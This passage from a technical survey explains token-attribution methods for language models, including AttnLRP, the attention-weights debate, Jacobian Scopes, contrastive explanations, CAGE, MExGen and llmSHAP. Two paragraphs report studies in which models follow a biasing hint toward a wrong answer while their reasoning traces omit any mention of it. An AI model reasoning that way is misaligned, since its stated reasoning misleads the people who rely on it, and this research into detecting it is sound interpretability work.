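Layer-wise relevance propagation divides up the target score by passing all of it back from the output to the input, one layer at a time. Its guiding principle is conservation, meaning the total stays the same in every layer.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which make this harder. A transformer alternates between feed-forward blocks, which process each token position separately, and attention blocks, which bring in information from other positions. In an attention block, the model computes a weight for each token it can draw on, uses softmax to make the weights add up to one, and takes a weighted average of lists of numbers called value vectors. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, worked out rules for passing relevance through all of these operations:

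1. The software runs the model and assigns the logit of the chosen token to the output as its relevance.
2. In a linear layer, each neuron adds up weighted inputs. The software divides the neuron's relevance in proportion to what each input contributed. If two inputs contributed 6 and 2 and the neuron has a relevance of 4, they receive 3 and 1. An input that feeds several neurons collects a share from each.
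3. An activation function turns one number into one other number, so the relevance passes through unchanged.
4. Attention multiplies weights by value vectors. The rule gives half of the relevance to each factor, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025). This is also the Shapley division of a product with a baseline of zero, since neither factor achieves anything without the other.
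5. The half that went to the weights passes back through softmax. If $x_i$ is an input to softmax, $s_i$ is the matching output and $R_i$ is that output's relevance, the input receives $x_i\bigl(R_i - s_i\sum_j R_j\bigr)$.
6. At the bottom of the network, the software adds up the relevance across each token's embedding to get the token's score.

In formal terms, the rule for linear layers is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}\,x_i}{z_j + \varepsilon}\,R_j$$

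where $w_{ji}$ is the weight from input $i$ to neuron $j$ and $z_j$ is the neuron's total. The small number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero when positive and negative contributions cancel out.

The softmax rule breaks strict conservation. Even when all its inputs are zero, softmax gives each of $N$ tokens a weight of $1/N$, so part of its output doesn't come from the inputs. Achtibat and colleagues let a bias term absorb the relevance of that part, because most earlier attempts to enforce conservation here could lead to severe numerical instability. *Revisiting LRP* shows that relevance is also lost because relevance methods for transformers left out positional encoding, which gives the model information about word order.

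In tests on Llama 2, Mixtral 8x7B and other models, Achtibat and colleagues found AttnLRP more faithful than the alternatives, and it needs only about as much computation as a single backward pass. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes an efficient version that runs an ordinary backward pass with modified rules at certain layers and multiplies the result by the input. AttnLRP also scores neurons inside the network. For the prompt "Ice bears live in the", Achtibat and colleagues used it to find a neuron connected with cold. They switched that neuron off and activated another connected with dry climates, which changed the model's answer from "Arctic" to "Desert".

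### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights look like ready-made attribution scores because the model already computes one for each token and they sum to 1. Many researchers used them as explanations until *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) challenged the practice.

Jain and Wallace argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should not produce the same prediction. They tested both conditions on ten datasets, mainly with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text in order. Attention weights correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effects of leaving out one word, while those two measures agreed well with each other. They also shuffled the weights and searched for weights as different as possible from the originals, and the prediction often barely changed.

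In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found Jain and Wallace's correlation results convincing but disputed the rest of their argument. Jain and Wallace had overwritten the attention weights by hand, separately for each text. In a real model, the weights come from trained components that have to work for every text, so the experiment didn't show that any trained model would produce the alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also rejected the second premise, arguing that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one.

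A further test gave every word equal weight to check whether the models needed attention at all. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one set of news articles and from 0.942 to 0.934 on another. Changing the attention weights in such a model proves little, since they hardly affect its accuracy.

Next, they trained complete models to make the original predictions with different attention weights. They succeeded, though the new weights differed less from the originals than those Jain and Wallace had found. They then tested both sets of weights in a simple classifier that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones, so the original weights contained information about which words matter. On medical records about anemia, however,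 the alternative weights worked just as well as the originals.

Recent work on attribution mostly treats raw attention weights as insufficient, for reasons beyond the 2019 experiments. A token can have a high weight but a value vector so small that it adds almost nothing, a problem that *Order in the Court* (2021) notes. Achtibat and colleagues object that attention weights are not specific to an output. At a given position, the weights are the same whether the analyst asks about "Reject" or "Approve". Attention weights also leave out the feed-forward blocks, which store much of a model's factual knowledge.

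Attention weights can still be useful as part of an attribution method. Serrano and Smith removed words and measured how soon the model's decision flipped. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) reports that, in their tests, attention multiplied by its gradient ranked the words better than attention alone. The later method AT2 learns from attention weights instead of using them directly as importance scores. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that some researchers think the value of attention as an explanation depends on the task. But Bastings and Filippova asked why anyone should repair attention when methods designed to measure importance already exist, and their objection still seems right for explaining a single output.

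### HETA and Jacobian Scopes

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, combine attention with two other measures. Their score for token $i$ is

$$\text{Attr}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

Here $M_i$ is the token's share of the attention-weighted information that reaches the target position. $S_i$ measures curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the token's embedding moves. $I_i$ measures how much masking the token shifts the model's next-token probabilities. The researchers set $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to 0.5.

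The curvature term is supposed to help where gradients vanish, but it can't help in one of the paper's examples. The function $\max(0, x_1+x_2-2)$ has zero gradient and zero curvature at the input (0, 0), even though raising $x_1$ to 2.1 would raise the output. Only the masking term could help there.

The HETA paper reports far better results than other methods achieved. On a dataset that places distracting sentences between related words such as "Japan" and "Tokyo", HETA scored 10.3 on a faithfulness measure, while the best of nine other methods scored 2.05. This lead is weak evidence until someone else reproduces it, because there are reasons to doubt the paper's numbers. The paper defines an alignment score that cannot exceed 1, because it subtracts one share of the total attribution from another, yet reports values of up to 5.10. It also reports a puzzling running time of less than half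 a second per text for the whole method, when masking each of 512 tokens in turn would take a model with six billion parameters several seconds on the graphics processor the researchers used, even at its top speed.

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, keep to a single backward pass and vary what they explain. Let $J_t$ be the table of slopes, or Jacobian, that links token $t$'s embedding to the final list of numbers $y$ from which the model computes its logits. The token's score is

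$$\lVert v^{\mathsf T} J_t \rVert$$

and the direction $v$ determines which aspect of the output it measures:

- Semantic Scope explains the logit of one chosen token. In a small Llama model, it traced the prediction "liberal" to the word "Columbia" in the prompt, and "conservative" to "the South".
- Fisher Scope explains the whole probability distribution, using the direction in which a small change in $y$ alters the distribution most. This suits translation, where several next words may be equally good.
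- Temperature Scope explains the model's confidence, using the length of $y$. A longer $y$ concentrates the probability on fewer tokens.

The KL divergence, the usual measure of distance between two distributions, is zero when nothing has changed and positive otherwise, so its gradient at the original input is always zero. Fisher Scope therefore uses the second-order term, which for a small shift $\delta$ in the embedding is $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\mathsf T}J_t^{\mathsf T}FJ_t\,\delta$. The method needs no extra passes because it can compute the matrix $F$ directly from the logits.

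Liu and colleagues tested the scores on six open models by blanking out the top-ranked tokens and measuring how far the log-probability of the correct word fell. Fisher and Temperature Scopes significantly beat the best established gradient method in 10 of 12 comparisons, and Integrated Gradients won one. The margins were often small. With the smallest Llama model on a word-prediction task, the measured fall was 1.32 for both scopes, 1.28 for Input × Gradient and 0.26 for random tokens. The comparison didn't include AttnLRP or any perturbation method such as KernelSHAP.

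Fisher and Temperature Scopes did surprisingly well, given that they don't use the correct word. Liu and colleagues suggest that the most likely words depend on the same tokens that shift the whole distribution. But both methods' scores are still local slopes, so a fact that the prompt repeats can look unimportant, as with sentences A and B.

### Cost and access

| Method | Computation for one target score | What the analyst needs |
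|---|---|---|
| Input × Gradient, AttnLRP, Jacobian Scopes | about one backward pass | weights |
| Integrated Gradients | 20 to 300 backward passes | weights |
| HETA | repeated backward passes for curvature, plus one masked run per token | weights |
| Deleting one feature at a time | one run per feature, plus one for the full input | the target score for each run |
| KernelSHAP | usually hundreds of runs or more | the target score for each run |

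A backward pass is fast when the software only needs gradients for the input. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, it took 0.027 seconds, compared with 0.069 seconds for the forward pass. It takes more memory than a forward pass, because the software has to keep intermediate results from every layer.

Access to the model's weights is often the bigger constraint. The developers of Llama, Qwen and Gemma publish theirs, but a bank that uses a commercial model over the internet usually can't see them. The bank could compute gradients on a similar open model, but the scores would explain that model's output, not the one the applicant received. The bank can still use perturbation methods, which work well enough if the interface returns log-probabilities.

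If the model returns only text, the bank has to estimate the probability of "Reject" by running each version of the application many times. With 100 runs per version, the eight versions of the three-sentence application take 800 runs. A hundred runs are still too few for the empty application, which the model rejects 0.3% of the time. They would most likely produce no rejections, and the log-odds of an estimated probability of zero are undefined.

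## What counts as the output when a model writes text

Explaining a model's answer could mean explaining one of its tokens or all of them. Because each token becomes input for the next one, the analyst also has to decide whether the model's own earlier tokens count as causes.

Nguyen gives the example of a user who asks a model to translate "The dog is black." into French. The model writes "Le chien est noir." One good explanation of "noir" points to "black" in the prompt, which accounts for the word's meaning. Another points to "Le chien est", since an adjective is likely to follow. Both are correct, because the network had all of these words as input when it predicted "noir".

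### The Attribution Contract

Nguyen argues that attribution scores for generated text have no fixed meaning until the analyst has made five choices, which together form an Attribution Contract:

- The target score, such as the logit or the log-probability of a token.
- What to hold fixed. A fixed token stays in the input at its real value. The method never removes or changes it, so it can't receive a score.
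- The output to explain, which may be a single token, a phrase or the whole answer.
- The process by which the model generates text. Most language models write from left to right, but some do not.
- The features that are eligible to receive a score. These may include the model's own earlier tokens.

For ordinary left-to-right models, Nguyen distinguishes three questions, which the table applies to the translation.

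| Question | Target score | Held fixed | Eligible features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token: what helped the model predict "noir" at that point? | log-probability of "noir" | nothing | prompt and generated prefix |
| One token given the prompt: which prompt words explain "noir", given what the model had already written? | log-probability of "noir" | "Le chien est" | prompt |
| Whole span: which prompt words explain the translation? | log-probability of "Le chien est noir" | "Le chien est noir" | prompt |

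In Nguyen's illustration, the same method assigns most of the attribution to "Le chien est" for the next-token question and to "black" once the prefix is fixed.

Fixing the prefix also changes the scores of the prompt words. Suppose the only two features are "black" and the prefix "Le chien est". Compared with an input that has neither, the log-probability of "noir" is 4 higher with only the prefix, 5 higher with only "black" and 10 higher with both. If both features are eligible, the Shapley value of "black" is the average of what it adds to an empty input and to the prefix, (5 + 6)/2 = 5.5, and the prefix gets 4.5. If the analyst holds the prefix fixed, "black" is the only feature left and gets 10 − 4 = 6. Completeness holds in both cases, but the total falls from 10 to 6 because it now includes only what the prompt adds once the prefix is there.

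The generation process matters most for diffusion language models. One common type starts from a fully masked text and fills in the positions over many rounds, in no fixed order, so there is no next token to explain. An analyst might instead ask which round determined the answer "Paris" to a question about the capital of France. To find out, the analyst has to alter one round and rerun the later ones, since deleting words from the prompt doesn't show which round mattered.

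Researchers often compare attribution methods that measure different things as if they were rivals. The three Jacobian Scopes, for example, use the same algorithm and differ only in the target score.

### The self-attribution fallacy

Suppose a model summarizes a document and includes a fact that the document doesn't contain. To find where the invented fact came from, a practitioner computes attribution scores for its first word, using the document and the preceding summary text as features. The few words just before it get most of the attribution, and the document gets little. She concludes that the document had nothing to do with the error.

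Nguyen calls this mistake the self-attribution fallacy. The scores may be right, because the words just before a token usually do a lot to make it likely. But they explain the next token given all the text before it, and the practitioner wanted to know which part of the document led to the invented fact. To find out, she would have to hold the summary fixed up to the error and score only the document, which might reveal a badly worded sentence. The two questions also lead to different repairs, one to how the model continues its own text and the other to a passage in the source.

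Scores can also overstate the document's influence. If only the document can receive scores, and the software displays them as percentages, some sentence will have the highest percentage even when the whole document barely affected the word. The practitioner should also check the total of the raw scores.

### How much the choices change the scores

Nguyen tested the choices by changing one at a time. Most experiments used OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, and the first 120 questions in the validation set of Natural Questions, a public collection of factual questions. The model answered in at most 16 tokens, always picking the most likely next token. Nguyen then used Integrated Gradients to explain the logit of each token, with all-zero embeddings as the baseline.

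When all earlier tokens could receive attribution, the generated prefix received 29% of the total, counting negative scores by their size. The question received 25%, and the system prompt, which holds standing instructions to the model, received 10%. The remaining 36% went to formatting tokens, much of it to the token that marks the start of the text, which tends to receive attention despite having no content. These scores shouldn't be read as an explanation in terms of the prompt, because the model's own words received slightly more attribution than the question did.

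Next, Nguyen held the prefix fixed and compared the new ranking of the prompt tokens with the old one. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the order stayed the same. In other runs, Nguyen left the prefix eligible for attribution and changed only the target score.

| Comparison | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix eligible or held fixed | 0.63 | 0.56 |
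| Logit or log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit or probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability or probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The low agreement between log-probability and probability is surprising, since both put the possible next tokens in the same order. The explanation lies in how their gradients are related:

$$\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$$

At any one input, the gradients of the probability and the log-probability differ only by the factor $p$, which is the same for every prompt token, so a plain gradient method would rank the tokens identically for both target scores. Integrated Gradients averages gradients over a path on which $p$ changes, so using probability as the target score gives more weight to the points where the model already assigns the word a high probability. Switching between the two scores can therefore change the ranking of the tokens, even though it looks like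 a harmless change of units.

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. As Integrated Gradients moves from the baseline to the input, the router may switch experts, which makes the output jump. The gradients don't include these jumps, so if the target score rises by 5 along the path and 2 of that comes from a jump, the attribution scores add up to only 3, which is 40% too low.

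Nguyen measured this gap on 60 questions. When the router chose experts afresh at every point on the path, the median gap was 56% with 20 points, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200, so adding points didn't reliably reduce it. When the router kept the experts it had chosen for the real input, the gap fell from 37% with 50 points to 17% with 200. The drawback of freezing the router is that, away from the real input, the scores describe a network that can't switch experts.

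Nguyen also tried Steerling-8B, a diffusion model that fills in words in an order that stays fixed during the calculation. The gap mostly shrank as the number of points grew. In one version of the model, it fell from 26% with 128 points to 18% with 256. This fits the idea that the generation process matters, but the two models differ in many other ways.

A ranking could still be useful when the gap was large. In a further test on OLMoE, Nguyen removed tokens in order of their scores and measured how quickly the target score fell. The target score fell faster than with a random order for 91% of the generated tokens, and the size of the gap was only weakly related to how well the ranking performed.

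These results all come from one attribution method, two main models and short factual answers. In a long answer, the prefix can be many times longer than the question, so the 29% figure may not hold. The contract also leaves the analyst to decide which question to ask. But the analyst has to choose whatever the exact figures are, because of how these models generate text.

### Why this word and not that one

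A contrastive explanation covers only why the model produced one token rather than a particular alternative. An ordinary explanation of "noir" covers everything about the word at once, including that it is French, an adjective, masculine and a colour. Most of these facts don't help someone who wants to know why the model didn't write "blanc".

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, explain why a model wrote one word instead of another. In one example, the older model GPT-2 continues the prompt "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary methods usually give the highest score to the word just before the prediction, here "from", because it calls for a verb ending in "-ing". But that would explain "crying" or "walking" equally well. The evidence for "barking" instead of "crying" is the word "dog", while the evidence for "barking" instead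 of "walking" is "stop".

Methods need only a small change to handle such questions. In the version that deletes one word at a time, the score of word $i$ is

$$S_i = \bigl[q_t(x) - q_t(x_{\neg i})\bigr] - \bigl[q_f(x) - q_f(x_{\neg i})\bigr]$$

where $q_t$ is the model's output for the token it wrote, $q_f$ is its output for the alternative, and $x_{\neg i}$ is the prompt without word $i$. Suppose that deleting "from" lowers the logits of "barking" and "crying" by 5 each. Its contrastive score is 5 − 5 = 0. If deleting "dog" lowers "barking" by 3 and "crying" by 0.5, its score is 2.5.

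A contrast also makes one of Nguyen's choices unnecessary. Softmax divides both probabilities by the same sum, which cancels out in the difference:

$$\log p_t - \log p_f = u_t - u_f$$

Logits and log-probabilities therefore give the same contrastive scores. In the loan example, the natural contrast is "Reject" against "Approve". If the model gives almost no probability to anything else, the difference between their logits is approximately the log-odds of "Reject".

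Yin and Neubig tested whether contrastive scores pick out the right evidence by using pairs of sentences that differ in one word, where only one sentence is grammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the word "teenagers" rules out "herself". Across 12 grammatical patterns, contrastive scores matched the known evidence better than ordinary scores did, especially when the evidence was far from the predicted word. Ordinary scores sometimes did no better than random numbers.

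In one experiment, ten graduate students in machine learning made 4,000 guesses about which of two words GPT-2 had assigned the higher probability. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 63.1% or 64.0% with ordinary scores, depending on the method, and 64.6% or 65.6% with contrastive scores. The advantage was statistically significant but small. When GPT-2 had assigned the higher probability to the wrong word, students with contrastive scores were right only 52% of the time, barely better than chance.

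Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, used AttnLRP to test the approach on mistakes that small Qwen3 models made on current benchmarks. For each failed answer, they looked for the first wrong token and a replacement that put the model back on course. Contrasting two tokens can explain a bad answer only if the answer depended on a single token. They found a clear pair for 41% of failures in mathematics, but only 17% to 21% on the other three benchmarks, which covered programming, instruction following and agent tasks.

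The scores were often informative where a clear pair existed. For example, one prompt prohibited commas, but the smallest model wrote one after "In the land of thy golden halls". The word "commas" in the prompt did not count against the comma in that model, though it clearly did in a larger one. Many mathematical errors remained unexplained. One model calculated $1.0175^{20}$, got as far as "1.4" and continued with 0 instead of 1. Scores for the words of the prompt are unlikely to show what went wrong in a calculation.

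### Influence that passes through earlier words

"Noir" is the masculine form of the French word for "black". The model used this form because "chien" is masculine, and it wrote "chien" because the prompt contained "dog". So "dog" influenced the form of "noir" indirectly, through "chien". If the analyst holds "Le chien est" fixed, this influence doesn't show up in the scores, because "chien" stays in place even when "dog" is removed.

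Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, propose a method called CAGE to trace such indirect influence. It works on top of an existing attribution method:

1. The existing method scores every earlier token, from the prompt or the prefix, for its effect on each generated token.
2. CAGE sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest so that the scores for each generated token add up to 1.
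3. Whatever credit a generated token has received, CAGE passes back to the tokens that produced it, until all of the credit has reached the prompt.

Suppose a prompt has two tokens, P1 and P2, and the answer has two tokens, y1 and y2. An attribution method assigns 0.9 of the credit for y1 to P1 and 0.1 to P2. For y2, it assigns 0.8 of the credit to y1 and 0.2 to P2.

| | P1 | P2 | y1 |
|---|---|---|---|
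| Direct sources of y1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| Direct sources of y2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Sources of y2 after tracing back | 0.72 | 0.28 | – |

P1 has no direct effect on y2, but it accounts for 0.9 of y1, which accounts for 0.8 of y2, so P1 receives 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. P2 receives its direct 0.2 plus 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 through y1, for a total of 0.28. Many existing methods add up only the direct scores of the prompt tokens, so they would give P1 a score of 0 and P2 a score of 0.2, missing the main source of y2.

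For longer texts, CAGE puts the direct scores into a matrix $A$, with one row for each token, and computes

$$Y = A(I-A)^{-1} = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. $A$ contains the direct influence, $A^2$ the influence through one intermediate token, $A^3$ the influence through two, and so on. The sum is finite because influence runs only from earlier tokens to later ones.

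The calculation relies on strong assumptions. Setting negative scores to zero removes every feature that counted against a word, such as the length of employment in the loan rejection. Scaling the scores to sum to 1 attributes each token entirely to the earlier text, even if the model mostly drew on what it learned in training. Without scaling, though, the scores could grow extremely large as they were propagated in Walker and Ewetz's tests. CAGE also passes credit back in fixed proportions, although "noir" may depend only on the gender of "chien" and not on its meaning. Walker and Ewetz describe CAGE as a structured abstraction, not a description of the network's internal computation.

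The paper's abstract reports average gains in faithfulness of up to 40%, but this figure measures coverage, which is slightly different. Walker and Ewetz took school mathematics problems, inserted the words "Unrelated sentence." between the real sentences, and checked whether the explanation of the final answer covered all the real ones. A sentence counted as covered if its share of the credit was between half and one and a half times an equal share. With four real sentences, that means between 12.5% and 37.5% each. CAGE raised coverage by 40% on average and by 134% at most, from 0.196 to 0.458. With Integrated Gradients as the starting method, the changes were much smaller, and coverage fell slightly for two of the four models. The test assumes that a model uses all the sentences a problem requires about equally, which may not be true of a particular model.

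Their other tests come closer to measuring faithfulness. They blanked out prompt sentences one after another, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured how quickly the probability of the original answer fell. CAGE improved on direct scores in all 120 comparisons, which covered four models, three datasets and five starting methods. The average improvement was between 11% and 16%, and the largest was 37%.

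### Rescoring the old answer or generating a new one

To measure how a sentence in the prompt affects a written answer, software usually deletes the sentence, feeds the original answer back in and recalculates the probability of each of its tokens, without generating any new text. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) rescores whole answers and single statements this way. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) rescores research ideas that a model generated from a set of papers, removing one paper at a time to see which parts of each idea depended on it.

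The main advantage of rescoring is that it avoids random variation. A newly sampled answer may differ from the old one for reasons unrelated to the deleted sentence. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed answer for this reason. The researchers gave models descriptions of moral conflicts, with or without a suggestion that the author was in the wrong. For one DeepSeek model, the suggestion lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 62.5%, but the researchers found an explicit mention of it in only 113 of 500 answers. Rescoring can reveal small shifts in the probability of individual words even when the answer never mentions the suggestion.

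If deleting a sentence barely changes the probability of the original answer, the sentence may be irrelevant, or the model may have learned the same fact in training. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, give the example of a manual page stating that a command works in an older version of a programming library. The page supports the model's answer, but deleting it changes little if the model already knows the command. All four methods they tested gave unreliable scores in such cases.

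Rescoring the old answer can also hide a sentence's influence if the answer repeats that sentence's content. Suppose the bank's model writes, "Reject. The applicant missed two payments, which suggests a high risk of default." An analyst deletes sentences A and B, which reported the missed payments, and rescores the words "a high risk of default". Their probability hardly changes, because the fixed text before them still mentions the missed payments. A and B seem to have had no influence on these words, although the model would probably not have written the sentence containing them if A and B had been missing.

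Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) show in *Thought Branches* that text a model has written can carry the influence of the prompt. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". For 40 questions on which the hint worked, they took a reasoning trace that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first part of the trace and let the model continue 100 times. The more of the trace they kept, the more often the model reached the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. Much of the hint's effect had passed into the trace, so an analyst who deleted the hint but held a long prefix of the trace fixed would underestimate that effect.

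The alternative is to delete part of the prompt and let the model write a new answer. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) does this with prompts split into three parts. One prompt asks how many hours two people need for a 360-piece puzzle and adds an instruction to give a smaller number than the calculation suggests. The model ignored the instruction and gave the correct answer, 1, in all five samples. When the puzzle size and working speeds were removed, it still answered 1 in four samples and answered 2 in the fifth. The answer changed in 20% of the samples, but that figure rests on a single answer, so a reliable estimate would take many more runs. In interviews for *Beyond One Output* (2026), people who design prompts for a living or for research also warned against judging a model by one output. One had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand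 hundreds of times.

Numbers are easy to compare, but an analyst who generates new, longer answers also needs a way to measure how much the texts differ. The extra work can be worthwhile, because rescoring the original answer doesn't show what the model would have written instead. In the loan example, deleting A and B lowers the probability of "Reject" from 90% to 2%. The model might then approve the loan, ask for the applicant's payment history or decline to give a recommendation, and the bank would have to generate new answers to find out which.

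## Methods built for long prompts and generated text

LIME and SHAP are hard to apply to language models for three reasons. Both methods need a number from every run, but the model returns text. A prompt may contain thousands of words, each of which could be a feature. Every run of a large model also takes time and costs money.

In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) address all three with a method called MExGen. They designed it for tasks such as summarizing an article or answering a question from a document, where a reader may want to know which passages the output came from.

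### Turning text into a number

If the analyst can get probabilities from the model, MExGen rescores the original answer. The score is the log-probability of the whole answer divided by its number of tokens, which makes scores comparable between long and short answers.

If the model returns only text, MExGen has it generate a new answer for each altered prompt and measures how similar each new answer is to the original. In the paper's example, the prompt includes a short biography of Beyoncé, and the original answer is that she was born and raised in Houston. Removing the passage about Houston changes the answer to a statement that the information is not in the text, which has a similarity of 0.01. Removing the words "and raised" changes the answer to say that she was born in Houston, which has a similarity of 0.4. This second answer is still correct, so a drop from 1 to 0.4 may seem too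 large, but another similarity measure could give a different number.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried five measures:

- Sim converts each answer into one list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares the lists.
- BERTScore does this for each token and matches the tokens of the two answers.
- BARTScore gives the new answer to a second language model and measures how probable that model finds the original one.
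- SUMM does nearly the same with a summarization model.
- Log NLI uses a model trained to judge whether one statement implies another.

In one test on news summaries, Sim and BERTScore ranked the parts of the article similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The log-probability ranking correlated less with the others, at 0.43 to 0.58. This may be partly because log-probabilities respond to small shifts that leave the written answer unchanged.

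Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend using log-probabilities when they are available, because the resulting explanations did well on every measure used to test them. But in a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, 57% thought the BERTScore explanations better described how the model had produced its summary, while 35% chose the log-probability explanations. The survey measured plausibility, so it doesn't overturn the recommendation.

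General similarity measures are a poor fit for the loan example because two letters to an applicant can share nearly all their wording but contain opposite decisions. The bank would do better to extract the decision from each new answer and count how often it is "Reject".

Several other methods also compare answers. TokenSHAP, which Goldshmidt and Horovicz introduced in 2024, estimates Shapley values for the tokens of a prompt by sampling combinations of them and comparing each new response with the original. gSMILE resembles LIME, but uses a statistical distance between outputs to fit its linear surrogate. FeatureSHAP applies Shapley values to programming tasks and treats larger parts of the prompt as features. Its developers surveyed 37 practitioners, who said the explanations helped them interpret the model's output. Like MExGen's survey, this one measured users' impressions.

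### Which interfaces return log-probabilities

Rescoring needs the probability of an answer that the analyst supplies. An interface that returns log-probabilities only for newly generated tokens and a few likely alternatives may not provide it. In the loan example, "Reject" has a probability of 0.3% when all three sentences are missing, so it could easily be left off a list of the most likely tokens. The analyst would then have no probability for the empty application. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore assume access to probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

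The researchers could not get log-probabilities from every model. The IBM service through which they used Llama 3 and Flan-UL2 returned only text, and they could not reliably get log-probabilities for DeepSeek-V3. With IBM's Granite 3.3, they could submit the prompt and the old answer together, request zero new tokens, and receive the log-probability of every submitted token, which rescoring requires.

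In 2025, OpenAI returned log-probabilities for some of its models, with at most 20 alternatives per position, and Anthropic returned none for Claude. These options vary by model, so an analyst needs to check the documentation for the exact model. Someone who runs an open model on their own hardware can get every log-probability.

### When the same prompt gives different answers

When the software generates new answers instead of rescoring the original one, the same coalition can get a different value on each run. Shapley's axioms assume that each coalition has one fixed value. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) worked out in *llmSHAP* which axioms still hold when the values vary.

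Completeness is the first to go. Take a prompt with two features, A and B. The target score is 0 for the empty prompt, 1 for the full prompt and 0.5 with B alone. With A alone, the model's answers vary, so the score is sometimes 0.6 and sometimes 0.4. The Shapley formula uses this value twice, once for each feature:

$$\phi_A = \tfrac12\bigl[v(A) - v(\varnothing)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[v(AB) - v(B)\bigr]$$

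$$\phi_B = \tfrac12\bigl[v(B) - v(\varnothing)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[v(AB) - v(A)\bigr]$$

If the software runs the model again for each formula, it might get 0.6 for the first and 0.4 for the second. Each feature then scores 0.55, so the total is 1.1 instead of 1.

Caching solves this by storing the first result for each coalition and reusing it. With 0.6 in both formulas, A scores 0.55 and B scores 0.45, for a total of 1. If the first draw had been 0.4, the scores would have been swapped. Caching therefore guarantees the right total, but the ranking of A and B still depends on one random draw. Averaging several answers per coalition makes the ranking more stable but requires more runs.

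Naudot and colleagues also prove that symmetry and the null-player property hold with or without caching. The null-player property guarantees a feature a score of zero only if the measured output is the same with and without it in every coalition. When answers vary at random, a feature that the model ignores will rarely meet this condition and will usually get a small positive or negative score by chance.

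Greedy decoding removes the randomness, so the axioms hold as usual. However, the scores explain the greedy answer, which may differ from the one a user received if their system samples its answers.

Naudot and colleagues also examine a method that needs less computation. It computes Shapley values inside a small window that slides along the prompt, leaving everything outside the window in place. With a window of two sentences, the loan application has two windows, A with B and B with C. In the first, A and B score 3 each. In the second, A is always present, so B scores 0 and C scores 2. Averaging each sentence's scores over the windows that contain it gives 3 for A, 1.5 for B and 2 for C. The total is 6.5 instead of 8, and B gets half as much as A for the same information only because it is in the middle.

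### From sentences to words

Scoring every word of a long document takes many model runs and produces a list that few people would want to read. MExGen starts with large units, such as paragraphs or sentences, and divides only the most important ones into phrases or words. The rest keep their original scores.

Suppose a document has 20 sentences of 25 words each. Scoring all 500 words at five runs per word would take 2,500 runs. MExGen can first delete each sentence once, which takes 20 runs. If it then splits only the highest-scoring sentence into words, 19 sentences and 25 words are left to score. At five runs each, these 44 units take 220 runs, for a total of 240.

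The drawback is that the second round depends on the first. In MExGen's tests on larger models, the first round deleted one sentence at a time. In the loan example, that gives A and B scores of zero. MExGen would then divide the sentence about renting into words, but not the two about missed payments.

Within each round, the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of units. MExGen can use three algorithms:

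- Leave-one-out deletes each unit once.
- C-LIME fits a linear surrogate as LIME does, but uses only five or ten runs per unit, where LIME by default uses thousands in total. It removes at most two or three units at a time, so the altered prompts stay close to the original.
- L-SHAP averages what a unit adds over combinations of its immediate neighbours, and leaves the rest of the text in place.

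These shortcuts affect how the algorithms handle repetition. L-SHAP can detect that A and B overlap if they are neighbours, but if ten other sentences stood between them, it would never remove both, and each would score zero. C-LIME can remove two distant sentences together. But if three sentences report the missed payments and C-LIME removes at most two at once, one always remains and all three score zero.

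Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested MExGen by removing the highest-scoring parts of each text, up to 20% of its tokens, and measuring how far the output moved from the original. They compared it with PartitionSHAP, a method from the SHAP software that handles long texts by giving whole spans of tokens the same score. They allowed PartitionSHAP at least as many runs as MExGen. The table shows three of the eight combinations of dataset and model. Higher numbers are better, and only numbers in the same row are comparable.

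| Task and model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (XSUM), DistilBART | 13.6 | 13.8 | 13.1 | 9.4 |
| News summaries (CNN/Daily Mail), Flan-UL2 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
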